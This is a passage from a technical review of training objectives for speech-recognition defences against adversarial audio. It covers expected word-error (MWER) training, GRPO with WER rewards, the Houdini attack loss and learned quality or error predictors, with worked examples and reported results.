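Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole chain. Nafez and colleagues timed one epoch of training on 30 hours of Polish speech, using a single RTX 4090 graphics card. For Whisper-medium, ordinary fine-tuning took 0.42 hours, adversarial fine-tuning 2.91 hours and TransferBreaker 5.20 hours. For wav2vec 2.0, the times were 0.14, 1.00 and 1.80 hours. TransferBreaker takes about twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and its four epochs for Whisper-medium took almost 21 hours. Using both kinds of perturbation for every example, instead of choosing one by coin toss, would have doubled the time and lowered WER under attack by only 0.4 points.

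TransferBreaker needs extra computation only during training because it adds nothing to the recogniser in use, whereas a front end such as Joshi and colleagues' denoiser has to process every recording. Freezing the recogniser reduces the number of weights to update, but the gradient still has to pass through it at every attack step.

Training on ordinary noise takes much less computation, but it offers little protection against targeted attacks. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four types of recogniser with and without background noise, echoes and changes of speed. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for up to 3,000 iterations on 300 recordings per model. For two of the recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and a Transformer, the attack produced the exact target phrase every time, with or without noise in training.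 For the other two, adding noise lowered the attack's success rate from 88.3% to 74.0% and from 98.3% to 96.0%.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise training improves robustness, based partly on their finding that successful attacks had to be louder. The signal-to-noise ratio differed by 0.3 to 3.4 dB. For wav2vec 2.0, changing only the speed of the training recordings had a larger effect (4.5 dB) than the full set of distortions, so noise may not be the main cause.

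### Dependence on one recogniser

Unlike a front end trained with a reconstruction loss, one trained through a recogniser may leave in or even add distortions that this recogniser ignores but that could affect another. Joshi and colleagues tested their denoiser only with the recogniser used to train it, so their results do not show whether it would protect a different one.

Because of this dependence, the front end may also need new training if an operator replaces or updates the recogniser. This is a smaller problem if the recogniser stays frozen. The developer also needs access to the recogniser's gradients, which commercial transcription services do not usually offer. The developer could train through a similar public recogniser, but the front end would then learn to protect that recogniser instead of the one it is meant to defend.

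Adding a reconstruction term could limit the dependence, because it would keep the output close to ordinary speech:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f(g_\phi(x+\delta^*)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, R\big(g_\phi(x+\delta^*),\, x\big) \Big]$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the attack finds, and $\lambda$ weights the reconstruction loss. A large $\lambda$ brings back the problems of that loss, and a small one lets the front end specialise in the recogniser it is trained with. Another option is to average the recogniser loss over several recognisers, but each added recogniser would increase the computation in every attack step.

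## Training on expected word errors

The recogniser loss measures how probable the true transcript is, but not how many words are wrong in the other transcripts that the recogniser might return. A developer can include both by counting the errors in every possible transcript and averaging the counts, weighted by the recogniser's probabilities:

$$E = \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, W(y')$$

Here $W(y')$ is the edit distance in words between the transcript $y'$ and the true transcript. This distance does not depend on the weights, so training changes only the probability of each transcript. These probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so the expected number of word errors has a usable gradient.

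If the true transcript has a probability of 0.30 and a single rival has the other 0.70, the expected number of errors is 0.7 when the rival has one wrong word and 3.5 when it has five. The cross-entropy loss is the same in both cases.

### The gradient

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla E = \sum_{y'} W(y')\, \nabla P(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, W(y')\, \nabla \ln P(y' \mid x)$$

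The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every error count therefore leaves the result unchanged. With $E$ as the constant, the formula becomes

$$\nabla E = \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, \big[W(y') - E\big]\, \nabla \ln P(y' \mid x)$$

Training lowers the probability of transcripts with more errors than average and raises the probability of those with fewer. The error count is used only as a weight, so it doesn't need to be differentiated. The gradient it weights, $\nabla \ln P(y' \mid x)$, is the ordinary recogniser-loss gradient for the transcript $y'$ with its sign reversed, so existing training software can calculate it.

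Take a recogniser that considers only three transcripts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and with 2, 0 and 1 errors. The expected number of errors is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. If each probability comes from a score $s_i$ through the usual softmax formula, $P_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, the gradient for each score is $P_i\,(W_i - E)$:

| Transcript | Probability | Word errors | Errors minus average | Gradient of expected errors | Gradient of cross-entropy |
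|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second (true) | 0.3 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

A positive gradient means that training lowers the score. Both objectives lower the first score and raise the second. Cross-entropy also lowers the third because that transcript is wrong, while training on expected word errors raises it slightly because the transcript has fewer word errors than average.

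Suppose training changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The expected number of errors falls to 1.05, but the search still returns the first transcript, which has two errors, so WER does not change. The gradients are now 0.43, −0.42 and −0.01, so training continues to raise the probability of the true transcript. If training moves another 0.03 of probability from the first transcript to the second, the expected number of errors falls only to 0.99, but the search returns the true transcript and both errors disappear.

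The expected number of errors can also fall while WER rises. Suppose three transcripts have 0, 1 and 4 errors and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The search returns the correct transcript, and the expected number of errors is 1.35. If the probabilities change to 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, the expected number falls to 0.88, but the search now returns the transcript with one error.

Training on expected word errors removes another weakness of cross-entropy, which scores each token as if the earlier tokens were correct. The expectation averages over transcripts that the recogniser could produce, so it includes the later mistakes that an early one causes. However, the gradient does not identify the wrong word, because every token in a transcript receives the same weight, $W(y') - E$. If all candidates begin with the same words, the weights for those words cancel out, but after the first difference,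 correct words can receive the same weight as wrong ones.

### Sampling, N-best lists and the added cross-entropy

With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{60}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so a program can't add up the whole expectation. One approximation draws $N$ transcripts at random according to the recogniser's probabilities:

$$\nabla E \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[W(y_i) - \overline{W}\big]\, \nabla \ln P(y_i \mid x)$$

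where $\overline{W}$ is the average number of errors in the sample. In the exact gradient, subtracting a constant has no effect, but here it reduces the noise. The table shows the estimated gradient for the first score in the three-transcript example when the program draws a single transcript. For simplicity, it subtracts the exact average of 1.2:

| Transcript drawn | Chance | Estimate without subtraction | Estimate with subtraction |
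|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The gradient estimate is right on average with or without subtracting the mean, but subtracting it cuts the standard deviation by almost three quarters. Without the subtraction, one draw in five gives a gradient with the wrong sign. Using the sample's own average as the mean multiplies the expected estimate by $1 - 1/N$, which only shortens the training step.

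The other approximation uses the N-best list from beam search and rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{N-best}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{P}_i \,\big(W(y_i) - \overline{W}\big), \qquad \hat{P}_i = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(y_j \mid x)}$$

In this version, subtracting the mean changes the loss but not its gradient, because the rescaled probabilities always add up to 1. The loss has no sampling noise, but it leaves out every transcript that isn't on the list.

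Rescaling hides how probable the list is as a whole. Suppose the true transcript has a probability of 0.10 and a rival with two errors has 0.05. If training halves both, the N-best loss stays the same, although the recogniser now favours unlisted transcripts more than before. Adding some cross-entropy counteracts this, because its value rises from 2.30 to 3.00:

$$L = L_{\text{N-best}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

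### Gains in voice search

Graves and Jaitly used samples to minimise the expected WER of a transducer. Prabhavalkar and colleagues later brought minimum word error rate (MWER) training to attention-based encoder-decoder recognisers. They started from recognisers trained on cross-entropy, since a randomly initialised one would rarely produce anything close to the true transcript. Their training set contained about 15 million Google voice searches, or 12,500 hours of speech. They used lists of four transcripts and gave the cross-entropy term a weight of $\lambda = 0.01$. They found this term important for stable training.

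On about 14,800 test recordings, WER fell from 8.1% to 7.5% for a recogniser whose encoder processes the audio in one direction. With a large word-level language model rescoring the candidates, it fell from 7.3% to 6.7%, a relative improvement of 8.2%. For a recogniser whose encoder processes the audio in both directions, WER fell from 7.2% to 6.9%, or from 6.6% to 6.2% with rescoring.

The choice of approximation mattered more than the length of the N-best list. Training on random samples halved the expected number of word errors on held-out recordings but raised the WER of the transcripts that beam search returned. Training on N-best lists reduced WER on these recordings by about 10.4%, and lists of four transcripts worked about as well as longer ones. Prabhavalkar and colleagues suspect that sampling directs training towards improbable transcripts that beam search would never return. Other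 researchers had succeeded with sampling on different recognisers, so the failure may not be general.

### Word error rate as a reward

The same gradient appears in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns from rewards. The recogniser's probabilities form the policy, a transcript is an action, and the reward is the negative error count. Policy-gradient methods make actions with above-average rewards more probable. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, identifies MWER training as REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, restricted to a finite list of transcripts. Speech researchers used the connection well before the recent interest in language models. *Reinforcement Learning of Speech Recognition System Based on Policy Gradient* (2017), for example, proposes a framework in which a recogniser learns from the selection of hypotheses.

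Many recent recognisers use a large language model as their decoder, and their developers have adopted a method from language-model training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each recording, the program samples a group of $G$ transcripts, gives each a reward $R_i$, such as its negative WER, and calculates how far that reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

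It then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\big(r_{i,t}\, A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the transcript. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the program drew the sample. With $c = 0.2$, training gains nothing from raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% before it draws new samples. The last term penalises distance from the starting model, so it limits drift somewhat as the added cross-entropy does in MWER training. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) notes that GRPO becomes similar to MWER when WER determines the reward.

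Unlike training on expected word errors, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Four transcripts with WERs of 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% receive values of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do four with WERs of 2%, 1%, 1% and 0%. GRPO therefore gives a recording whose transcripts differ slightly in WER as much weight as one whose transcripts differ widely. With two samples, as in *Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (2026), the size of the difference has no influence, because any two unequal rewards produce the same pair of equal and opposite values.

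### Results at Amazon

Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, applied GRPO to two Amazon recognisers whose language models have 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first trained both on about 88,000 hours of transcribed speech, then ran at most 5,000 GRPO steps with negative WER as the reward. The table shows WER in per cent. The last three test sets come from collections that they did not use in training:

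| Test recordings | 2B, before | 2B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Speech (varied English) | 23.5 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 5.48 | 5.49 | 4.87 | 4.95 |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech) | 10.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| TED talks | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| AMI meetings, close microphones | 56.0 | 20.0 | 100.3 | 22.2 |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 87.9 | 37.6 | 228.0 | 39.7 |

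The 18.4% relative improvement that Shivakumar and colleagues highlight comes from German VoxPopuli recordings, where the larger model's WER fell from 10.9% to 8.89%. On audiobooks, where both models were already accurate, GRPO changed little.

GRPO's large gains on meetings came almost entirely from removing inserted words, which nobody had said. For the smaller model with close microphones, insertions fell from 38.4% to 2.8% of the reference words, while deletions rose slightly and substitutions fell by one point. Training left the speech encoder frozen, so the improvement came from how the language model used the encoder's output. A defence placed in front of an unchanged recogniser can't change how the decoder behaves, so these figures are a poor guide to how much such a defence would gain.

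Shivakumar and colleagues tried two other rewards. One was minus the number of errors, not divided by transcript length, and the other was 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 otherwise. On People's Speech, the smaller model had a WER of 21.5% with either error-based reward and 22.3% with the all-or-nothing reward. They suggest that the model rarely transcribed difficult recordings perfectly, so the all-or-nothing reward was usually the same for the whole group. This would probably be a serious problem under attack.

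### How much the reward itself contributes

More training can improve a recogniser whatever its objective, so a fair comparison continues supervised training for the same length of time. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) makes this comparison with 15,285 selected clips. An extra epoch of GRPO reduced WER by 1.8% and CER by 5.8% relative to the supervised model, whereas an extra supervised epoch on the same clips made both worse. The number of word substitutions rose slightly, from 114,755 to 115,272. Some fragments and unrelated words were replaced by spellings close to the correct word, which still count as full word errors but have fewer wrong letters.

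Shivakumar and colleagues made a similar comparison on meetings. Trained on AMI recordings, the smaller model had a WER of 19.2% on close microphones with supervised training and 15.6% with GRPO. For the distant microphone, the rates were 44.3% and 32.0%.

A reward based only on WER does not always help. In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba team trained a recogniser with groups of 12 transcripts. With a WER reward and randomly chosen recordings, WER fell from 10.25% to 10.17% on short clips but rose from 6.35% to 6.63% on clips longer than 20 seconds. Adding penalties for invented text, rewards for keywords and deliberately chosen difficult recordings lowered the rates to 9.71% and 6.03%. Because the rewards and the data both changed, these figures do not separate their effects.

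*Fun-ASR Technical Report* gives an average WER of 13.32% on noisy recordings from 11 kinds of places, such as canteens and shops, for a recogniser without special training. Training on noisy speech reduced this to 11.58%, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 11.45%, though it made recognition slightly worse in two of the 11 kinds of places. The change in training data reduced errors far more than the change of objective.

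Developers now use such rewards for different tasks. *Thinking in cocktail party* (2025) combines 1 − WER with a reward for correctly formatted output to transcribe one chosen speaker among several. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026), a live transcription system, has eight reward components, with CER as the main measure of recognition. In both, the recogniser itself learns from the reward.

### Training a recogniser that is already accurate

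Novosad found that MWER training can damage an accurate recogniser. He used a small CTC model and 100 hours of LibriSpeech recordings that it already transcribed almost perfectly. On 5,000 of them, greedy search had a WER of 1.09%. Choosing the best of four sampled candidates would have lowered this by only 0.007 percentage points. In four experiments, MWER training raised WER on separate, more difficult recordings from 6.67% to between 12.85% and 15.57%. GRPO-style clipping did not prevent this.

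Novosad attributes the collapse to the lack of a useful reward, since the candidates were almost never better than the transcript the recogniser already returned. The loss may also have contributed, because as Novosad writes it, every distinct candidate counts equally, whatever its probability. Suppose the true transcript has a probability of 0.97 and each of three rivals has one error and a probability of 0.01. In the probability-weighted loss, the gradient for each rival's score is 0.0097. In Novosad's version it is 0.25, about 26 times as large, so training keeps making large updates when there is little left to correct. The formula also lacks the cross-entropy term that Prabhavalkar and colleagues found important.

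MWER training failed to help another CTC model even though the reward was useful. The best of the candidates had a WER 0.74 points lower than greedy search on the training recordings, but 3,000 steps of MWER training raised WER on the separate recordings from 7.07% to 7.31%. Novosad tested only small CTC models on read speech, but the results suggest that a training objective closer to WER does not always help.

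### Continuing the gradient to a front-end defence

The objective can also train a front end $g_\phi$ in front of a frozen recogniser. For each attacked recording, the program computes the defence's output $\hat{x} = g_\phi(x+\delta^*)$, runs beam search on it and counts the word errors in each listed transcript. It then keeps the list fixed and follows the gradient through the recogniser to the audio, and from there to the weights of the front end:

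$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{N-best}}}{\partial \phi} = \sum_t \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{P}_i\, \big(W(y_i) - \hat{E}\big)\, \frac{\partial \ln P(y_i \mid \hat{x})}{\partial \hat{x}_t} \right] \frac{\partial \hat{x}_t}{\partial \phi}$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the average number of errors, weighted by the rescaled probabilities. The outer sum runs over the samples of the waveform, as with the recogniser loss, but the term in brackets combines the recogniser's sensitivities for several transcripts.

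Training on expected word errors can change what the front end learns. In the earlier example, the three transcripts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct. Suppose that raising one audio sample moves probability from the first transcript, which has two errors, to the third, which has one, so that the logarithms of the three probabilities change at rates of −0.4, 0 and 1.0. Training on cross-entropy would not alter the sample, because the correct transcript's probability stays the same. The expected number of errors changes at a rate of 0.40 × (−0.4) − 0.36 × 0 − 0.04 × 1.0 = −0.20, so training on expected errors raises the sample.

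Passing a gradient through a recogniser to update only the front end is an established technique. *End-to-end Music-mixed Speech Recognition* (2020) describes it for speech mixed with music, using the recogniser's ordinary loss. Training on expected word errors instead changes only the loss, so the developer still needs access to the recogniser's gradients.

### Rewards for the front end's own output

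A front end can also learn from recognition errors without any gradient from the recogniser. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Speech Enhancement for Robust Speech Recognition*, built one for recognisers that come from a third party. For each short stretch of audio, a small network chose one of 32 masks, each of which kept some frequency bands and removed the others. The recogniser then transcribed the noisy and the processed recording, and the reward was

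$$R = \tanh\big(10\,(z_{\text{noisy}} - z_{\text{processed}})\big)$$

where $z$ is the error rate for the recording. Positive rewards made the network's choices more likely. Negative rewards favoured the mask closest to the ideal one, which Shen and colleagues calculated from the clean speech and the noise. They also used the difference from the clean signal to divide the reward among the stretches of a recording, so their method did not abandon signal comparison altogether.

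The network was trained on 460 Mandarin news recordings mixed with a baby's cries. The character error rate (CER) fell from 56.14% to 49.18% when the noise was 5 dB below the speech, and from 81.40% to 65.75% when the two were equally loud. The test covered only 30 recordings, one kind of noise and no attacks. The masks would probably work less well against an adversarial perturbation, because a mask that keeps a frequency band also keeps any perturbation inside it.

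More flexible front ends can use the same idea if their output is random. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) trains a model that writes enhanced speech as a sequence of audio tokens. The program samples several complete outputs for each noisy recording, turns them into waveforms and scores each one, much as GRPO scores transcripts. The rewards in this work are perceptual, but a developer could replace them with negative WER. For an attacked input $x'$, the gradient would be

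$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[W\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x')} \Big[ \big(W(\hat{y}(\hat{x})) - b\big)\, \nabla_\phi \ln p_\phi(\hat{x} \mid x') \Big]$$

where $\hat{y}(\hat{x})$ is the transcript that the search returns and $b$ is the average number of errors. This expectation runs over different versions of the audio, not different transcripts of the same audio. Its error counts come from the transcripts that users would actually receive, so it avoids the mismatch between sampling and beam search that Prabhavalkar and colleagues suspected. It would also work with a recogniser that returns only text, at least if the developer can obtain training attacks some other way. The drawback is that each output requires a complete transcription and returns a single reward, whereas a gradient through the recogniser provides 16,000 values per second of audio.

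A limited search of the literature found no defence against adversarial attacks trained on expected word errors or with WER as a reward. Joshi and colleagues came close by training a denoiser through a frozen recogniser, but they used the recogniser's loss. Shen and colleagues trained a front end using recognition errors, but only with ordinary noise.

### What could go wrong under attack

The following problems are analysis, based on the formulas and on experiments with ordinary speech. Nobody appears to have measured them in a defence.

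Under a strong attack, all the transcripts in the N-best list may have the same number of word errors, which makes the N-best gradient zero. A small difference in error counts can be worse than no difference. Suppose the true sentence is "This is the human ASR output" and the list contains "Transfer is sand from my account" and "Transfer a sand from my account". The first has five errors and the second has six, because "is" happens to match. Training would make the first more probable, which does not help recover the speaker's sentence.

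Adding the true transcript to the list would hardly help. If its rescaled probability is one in a million and the average number of errors is 5.4, the gradient for its score is about −0.000005. The cross-entropy gradient is almost −1, or −0.01 after multiplication by Prabhavalkar and colleagues' weight of 0.01. That is still nearly 2,000 times as large, so cross-entropy would supply almost all of the gradient for that score until the true transcript became much more probable. A sensible procedure would therefore begin with a defence that has already learned to resist attacks by training on the recogniser loss.

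At the other extreme, weak attacks may leave every transcript correct, and Novosad's results suggest that training on such lists can do harm. Expected word errors are most informative when a recording's list contains both better and worse transcripts. Developers of ordinary recognisers have to search for such recordings, but a developer of a defence can produce them by adjusting the attack strength for each recording until the candidates differ. Drawing the strength at random, as Joshi and colleagues did, would produce some of them without this adjustment.

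Sampling noise also grows as the correct transcript becomes rarer. If that transcript has a probability of 0.02, four samples leave it out 92% of the time and 12 samples leave it out 78% of the time. An N-best list has the advantage here because it would include the correct transcript whenever it is among the N most probable candidates. In adversarial training, the perturbation changes with every update, so the program can't collect more transcripts of the same attacked audio across updates.

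The objective may even reward a defence for muting the recording, since this can lower the expected number of errors when the defence cannot recover a sentence and the attacked transcript contains many inserted words. In Shivakumar and colleagues' test with the larger model and a distant microphone, deletions rose from 17.4% to 20.2% as insertions fell sharply. The change was worthwhile for the meetings, but it shows that training can lower WER while losing more of what people said. Keeping the cross-entropy term would discourage muting, because the recogniser gives the true transcript a very low probability when the recording is silent.

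The amount of computation depends on what the attack maximises during training. With Joshi and colleagues' seven PGD steps, each update requires eight forward and backward passes. If the attack still maximises the recogniser loss, beam search runs once, after the attack has finished, but the perturbations may not cause the most word errors. If the attack maximises expected word errors instead, each of its steps needs a new list of transcripts, so beam search runs eight times per update. Generating transcripts is slow even without attacks. In *Fun-ASR Technical Report*, one training step on about an hour of audio took 54.6 seconds on eight A100 graphics cards, and generating transcripts took up most of that time.

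### Counting some errors more than others

Because the error count needs no derivative, a developer can replace it with any score for a finished transcript. This makes meaning-based measures usable in training. For example, a developer could add a penalty for reversing the meaning:

$$W'(y') = W(y') + \mu\, C(y')$$

where $C(y')$ is 1 if the transcript contradicts the true sentence and 0 otherwise. With $\mu = 4$, "he is a bad person" would count as five errors instead of one when the speaker said "he is a good person", while "he is the good person" would still count as one. Rewards for keywords, as in Gao and colleagues' recogniser, already follow this principle, and Shivakumar and colleagues suggest semantic rewards as future work.

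The penalty would also train the defence on the scoring program's mistakes. Armory's entailment program reported some contradictions even without an attack, and any that were false would train the defence to avoid harmless wording. The developer would need to check the defence with a different program, because the defence might learn to exploit weaknesses in the one that supplied the penalty.

To test whether training on expected word errors helps a defence, a developer could start two copies from the same adversarially trained front end and continue training one with cross-entropy and the other with the combined loss. Both copies should use the same recordings, attack strengths and number of updates, with new attacks generated against each copy. Without the cross-entropy copy, any improvement might come from the additional attacks rather than from counting word errors.

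## Differentiable stand-ins for word error rate

Averaging word errors over many transcripts requires generating and scoring those transcripts at every update. Other methods replace the word error rate with a single smooth quantity. They combine the error count with the recogniser's scores, train a network to predict the error rate, or smooth the edit distance calculation.

### Houdini

Cisse and colleagues designed Houdini as a loss for attackers. Let $s(y)$ be the score that the recogniser gives the true transcript, and $s(\hat{y})$ the score of the transcript it returns. The loss is

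$$L_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\, s(y) - s(\hat{y}) < \gamma \,\big] \cdot W(\hat{y})$$

The first factor is the probability that the true transcript's score does not exceed the returned transcript's score by a random margin $\gamma$. The second is the number of word errors, or the WER. When the true transcript scores far below the returned one, the first factor is close to 1, and the loss nearly equals the error count.

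The error count stays constant under small changes to the audio, but the probability varies smoothly, so the gradient comes entirely from the first factor. With $m = s(y) - s(\hat{y})$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_H}{\partial s(y)} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-m^2/2}\, W(\hat{y}), \qquad \frac{\partial L_H}{\partial s(\hat{y})} = +\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-m^2/2}\, W(\hat{y})$$

All other transcripts have a gradient of zero. The CTC loss already includes a procedure that sums over the alignments of a given transcript. This procedure supplies both scores, so the program needs only one search per update.

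Suppose the returned transcript has two errors and the scores are logarithms of probabilities:

| Margin $m$ | Returned transcript compared with the true one | $L_H$ | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 times as probable | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 2.7 times | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| −3 | 20 times | 2.00 | 0.009 |
| −6 | 403 times | 2.00 | 0.00000001 |

Cisse and colleagues compared attacks based on Houdini and on the CTC loss, using all 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set. Their recogniser resembled DeepSpeech 2 and had a WER of 12% without an attack. At the smallest of four perturbation limits, the CTC attack raised WER to 20%. Houdini raised it to 2.3 times that level, or about 46%, and produced a CER 1.8 times as high as the CTC attack did. Houdini also caused more errors at the other three limits. About 100 listeners could tell 53.73% of its examples from the originals,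 where guessing would give 50%.

The experiment is weaker evidence for counting word errors than it seems. Cisse and colleagues set $\hat{y}$ to "Forty Two" for every recording. This phrase has a WER of 100% against any sentence of two or more words that contains neither "Forty" nor "Two", so the WER factor in the loss was almost always the same. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, such as FGSM, is unaffected by this factor anyway, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Houdini's advantage probably came from pushing the recogniser towards a specific rival transcript, whereas the CTC attack only pushed it away from the true one.

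### Minimising Houdini in a defence

The error count does matter in training, because each update combines the gradients of many recordings. A developer could train a defence by minimising $L_H$ on attacked recordings, where $\hat{y}$ is the recogniser's transcript of the defence's output. A recording with five errors would then have five times as much influence as a recording with one error and the same margin.

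Houdini would also correctly rank the two defence versions compared earlier, of which version A had the lower cross-entropy but the wrong transcript. Version B has a Houdini loss of zero because its transcript is correct, while version A's loss is about 0.56 times its number of errors. If the search always finds the highest-scoring transcript, $m$ is never positive and the first factor is at least one half. The number of errors is therefore at most twice the Houdini loss, so a defence with a very low loss also has few word errors.

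A low loss could be hard to reach, though, because under a strong attack the true transcript may be a million times less probable than the returned one, which makes the gradient practically zero. Dividing the scores by a constant would help. With a constant of 10, the gradient in the last row of the table becomes 0.067. The gradient is also zero for a correct transcript, even one that is only slightly more probable than the next, so training would not make it any safer. Adding cross-entropy would address both problems. The loss also still jumps when a different transcript becomes the most probable.

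A limited search of the literature found no defence trained by minimising Houdini, so these points are analysis and not experimental results.

Cisse and colleagues also discuss an older alternative, the structured probit loss. It adds random noise to the model's weights, runs the search and averages the errors over many repetitions. The average is smooth, but a stable gradient requires hundreds to thousands of searches per update, which Houdini avoids.

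### Networks that predict a score

A developer can also train a network $Q$ to predict a score that has no usable gradient, then freeze $Q$ and use its prediction as a loss. *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding* (2020) describes this approach for evaluation metrics in general. In a related method, Bahdanau and colleagues train the system itself to give each possible output a score that matches the error the output would cause.

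Speech researchers have mostly predicted sound quality. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a convolutional network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ from the spectrograms of a degraded recording and its clean original. They placed it behind an enhancement network that they had already trained on squared error, and minimised

$$L = \big(1 - Q(g(x'),\, x)\big)^2$$

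with PESQ rescaled so that its maximum is 1. On the Voice Bank corpus, average PESQ rose from 2.53 to 2.71. In a separate test on TIMIT recordings, 15 listeners preferred the result to that of training on squared error.

The improvement lasted only a few updates, after which the predicted score kept rising while the true PESQ fell. Fu and colleagues explain that Quality-Net had never received the kind of audio that the updated enhancement network produced, and they compare the effect to an adversarial attack. The comparison fits because the training and an attack both follow a network's gradient to an input that produces a misleading output.

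A predictor can be accurate and still have a useless gradient. Suppose its estimate differs from the true score by $0.01 \sin(1000a)$, where $a$ is the value of one audio sample. The estimate is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. Fu and colleagues limited how fast Quality-Net's output could change, which reduces this problem. But a very tight limit would not suit a WER predictor, because a small perturbation can sharply raise a recogniser's WER.

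Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, measured how small a change can mislead DNSMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings without a clean reference. In one example, a perturbation 36 dB below the speech lowered all three of its scores from about 4 to 1. In a test with 35 people, none could reliably tell attacked recordings from originals. Retraining on such examples cut the prediction error by more than half, but Lin and colleagues used perturbations computed against the old network and did not report a new attack on the retrained one.

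### Predicting recognition errors

*Effect of noise suppression losses on speech distortion and ASR performance* (Braun and Gamper, 2021) used a pretrained network that estimates WER from the audio alone. Each recording's spectral loss was multiplied by this estimate, so recordings with higher predicted WER counted for more. With this weighting, WER rose from 30.1% to 30.5% on very noisy recordings and fell from 18.4% to 18.2% on meetings. Both rates were lower without any enhancement, at 27.9% and 16.5%. Braun and Gamper suspect that the predictor did not help on noisy speech because the recognisers used to train it had been trained mostly on clean speech.

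This problem would be worse under attack. Prescott and colleagues found that an attack can cause far more word errors than random noise with a similar PESQ score. A predictor trained only on noisy speech has no examples of this difference to learn from, so its gradient would steer the defence towards removing ordinary noise, much as a reconstruction loss does.

Some predictors also receive a transcript. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) estimates WER from one vector for the speech and another for a candidate transcript, and uses the estimate to select training data. Using this predictor as a loss for a defence would be risky because, if the candidate is the attacker's phrase, the defence could lower the predicted WER by making the audio sound more like that phrase. Supplying the true transcript instead would avoid this, but the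 estimate would then measure how well the audio matches the speaker's words, regardless of what the recogniser outputs.

### Retraining the predictor

*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) proposed updating the predictor and the enhancement network in turn, so that the predictor keeps learning from the latest outputs. *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) refined the method and raised PESQ by 0.3, to 3.15. According to *From Evaluation to Optimization* (Tsao, 2025), a review of such predictors, the refinements include training the predictor on unprocessed noisy speech and on stored older outputs. Tsao, who helped develop these methods, considers a retrained predictor more robust than a fixed one. Despite its better PESQ score, MetricGAN+ made recognition worse in Chondhekar and colleagues' test.

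Sawata, Kashiwagi and Takahashi (2021), in *Improving Character Error Rate Is Not Equal to Having Clean Speech*, replaced PESQ with CER. Their predictor $Q$ and front end $g$ take turns minimising

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(x,x) - z(x)\big)^2 + \big(Q(x',x) - z(x')\big)^2 + \big(Q(g(x'),x) - z(g(x'))\big)^2\Big]$$

$$L_g = \mathbb{E}\Big[Q(g(x'),x)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the clean recording, $x'$ is the noisy one, and $z$ is the character error rate (CER) of the recogniser's transcript, capped at 100% because larger values disrupted training. The recogniser only has to return text, so the method works with a commercial service. But the recogniser has to transcribe new audio throughout training, and the developer needs correct transcripts to calculate the CER.

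The table shows the results on 286 noisy recordings. The segmental SNR is an average over short stretches of audio:

| Training of the front end | CER | PESQ | Segmental SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No front end | 11.0% | 2.77 | 1.17 |
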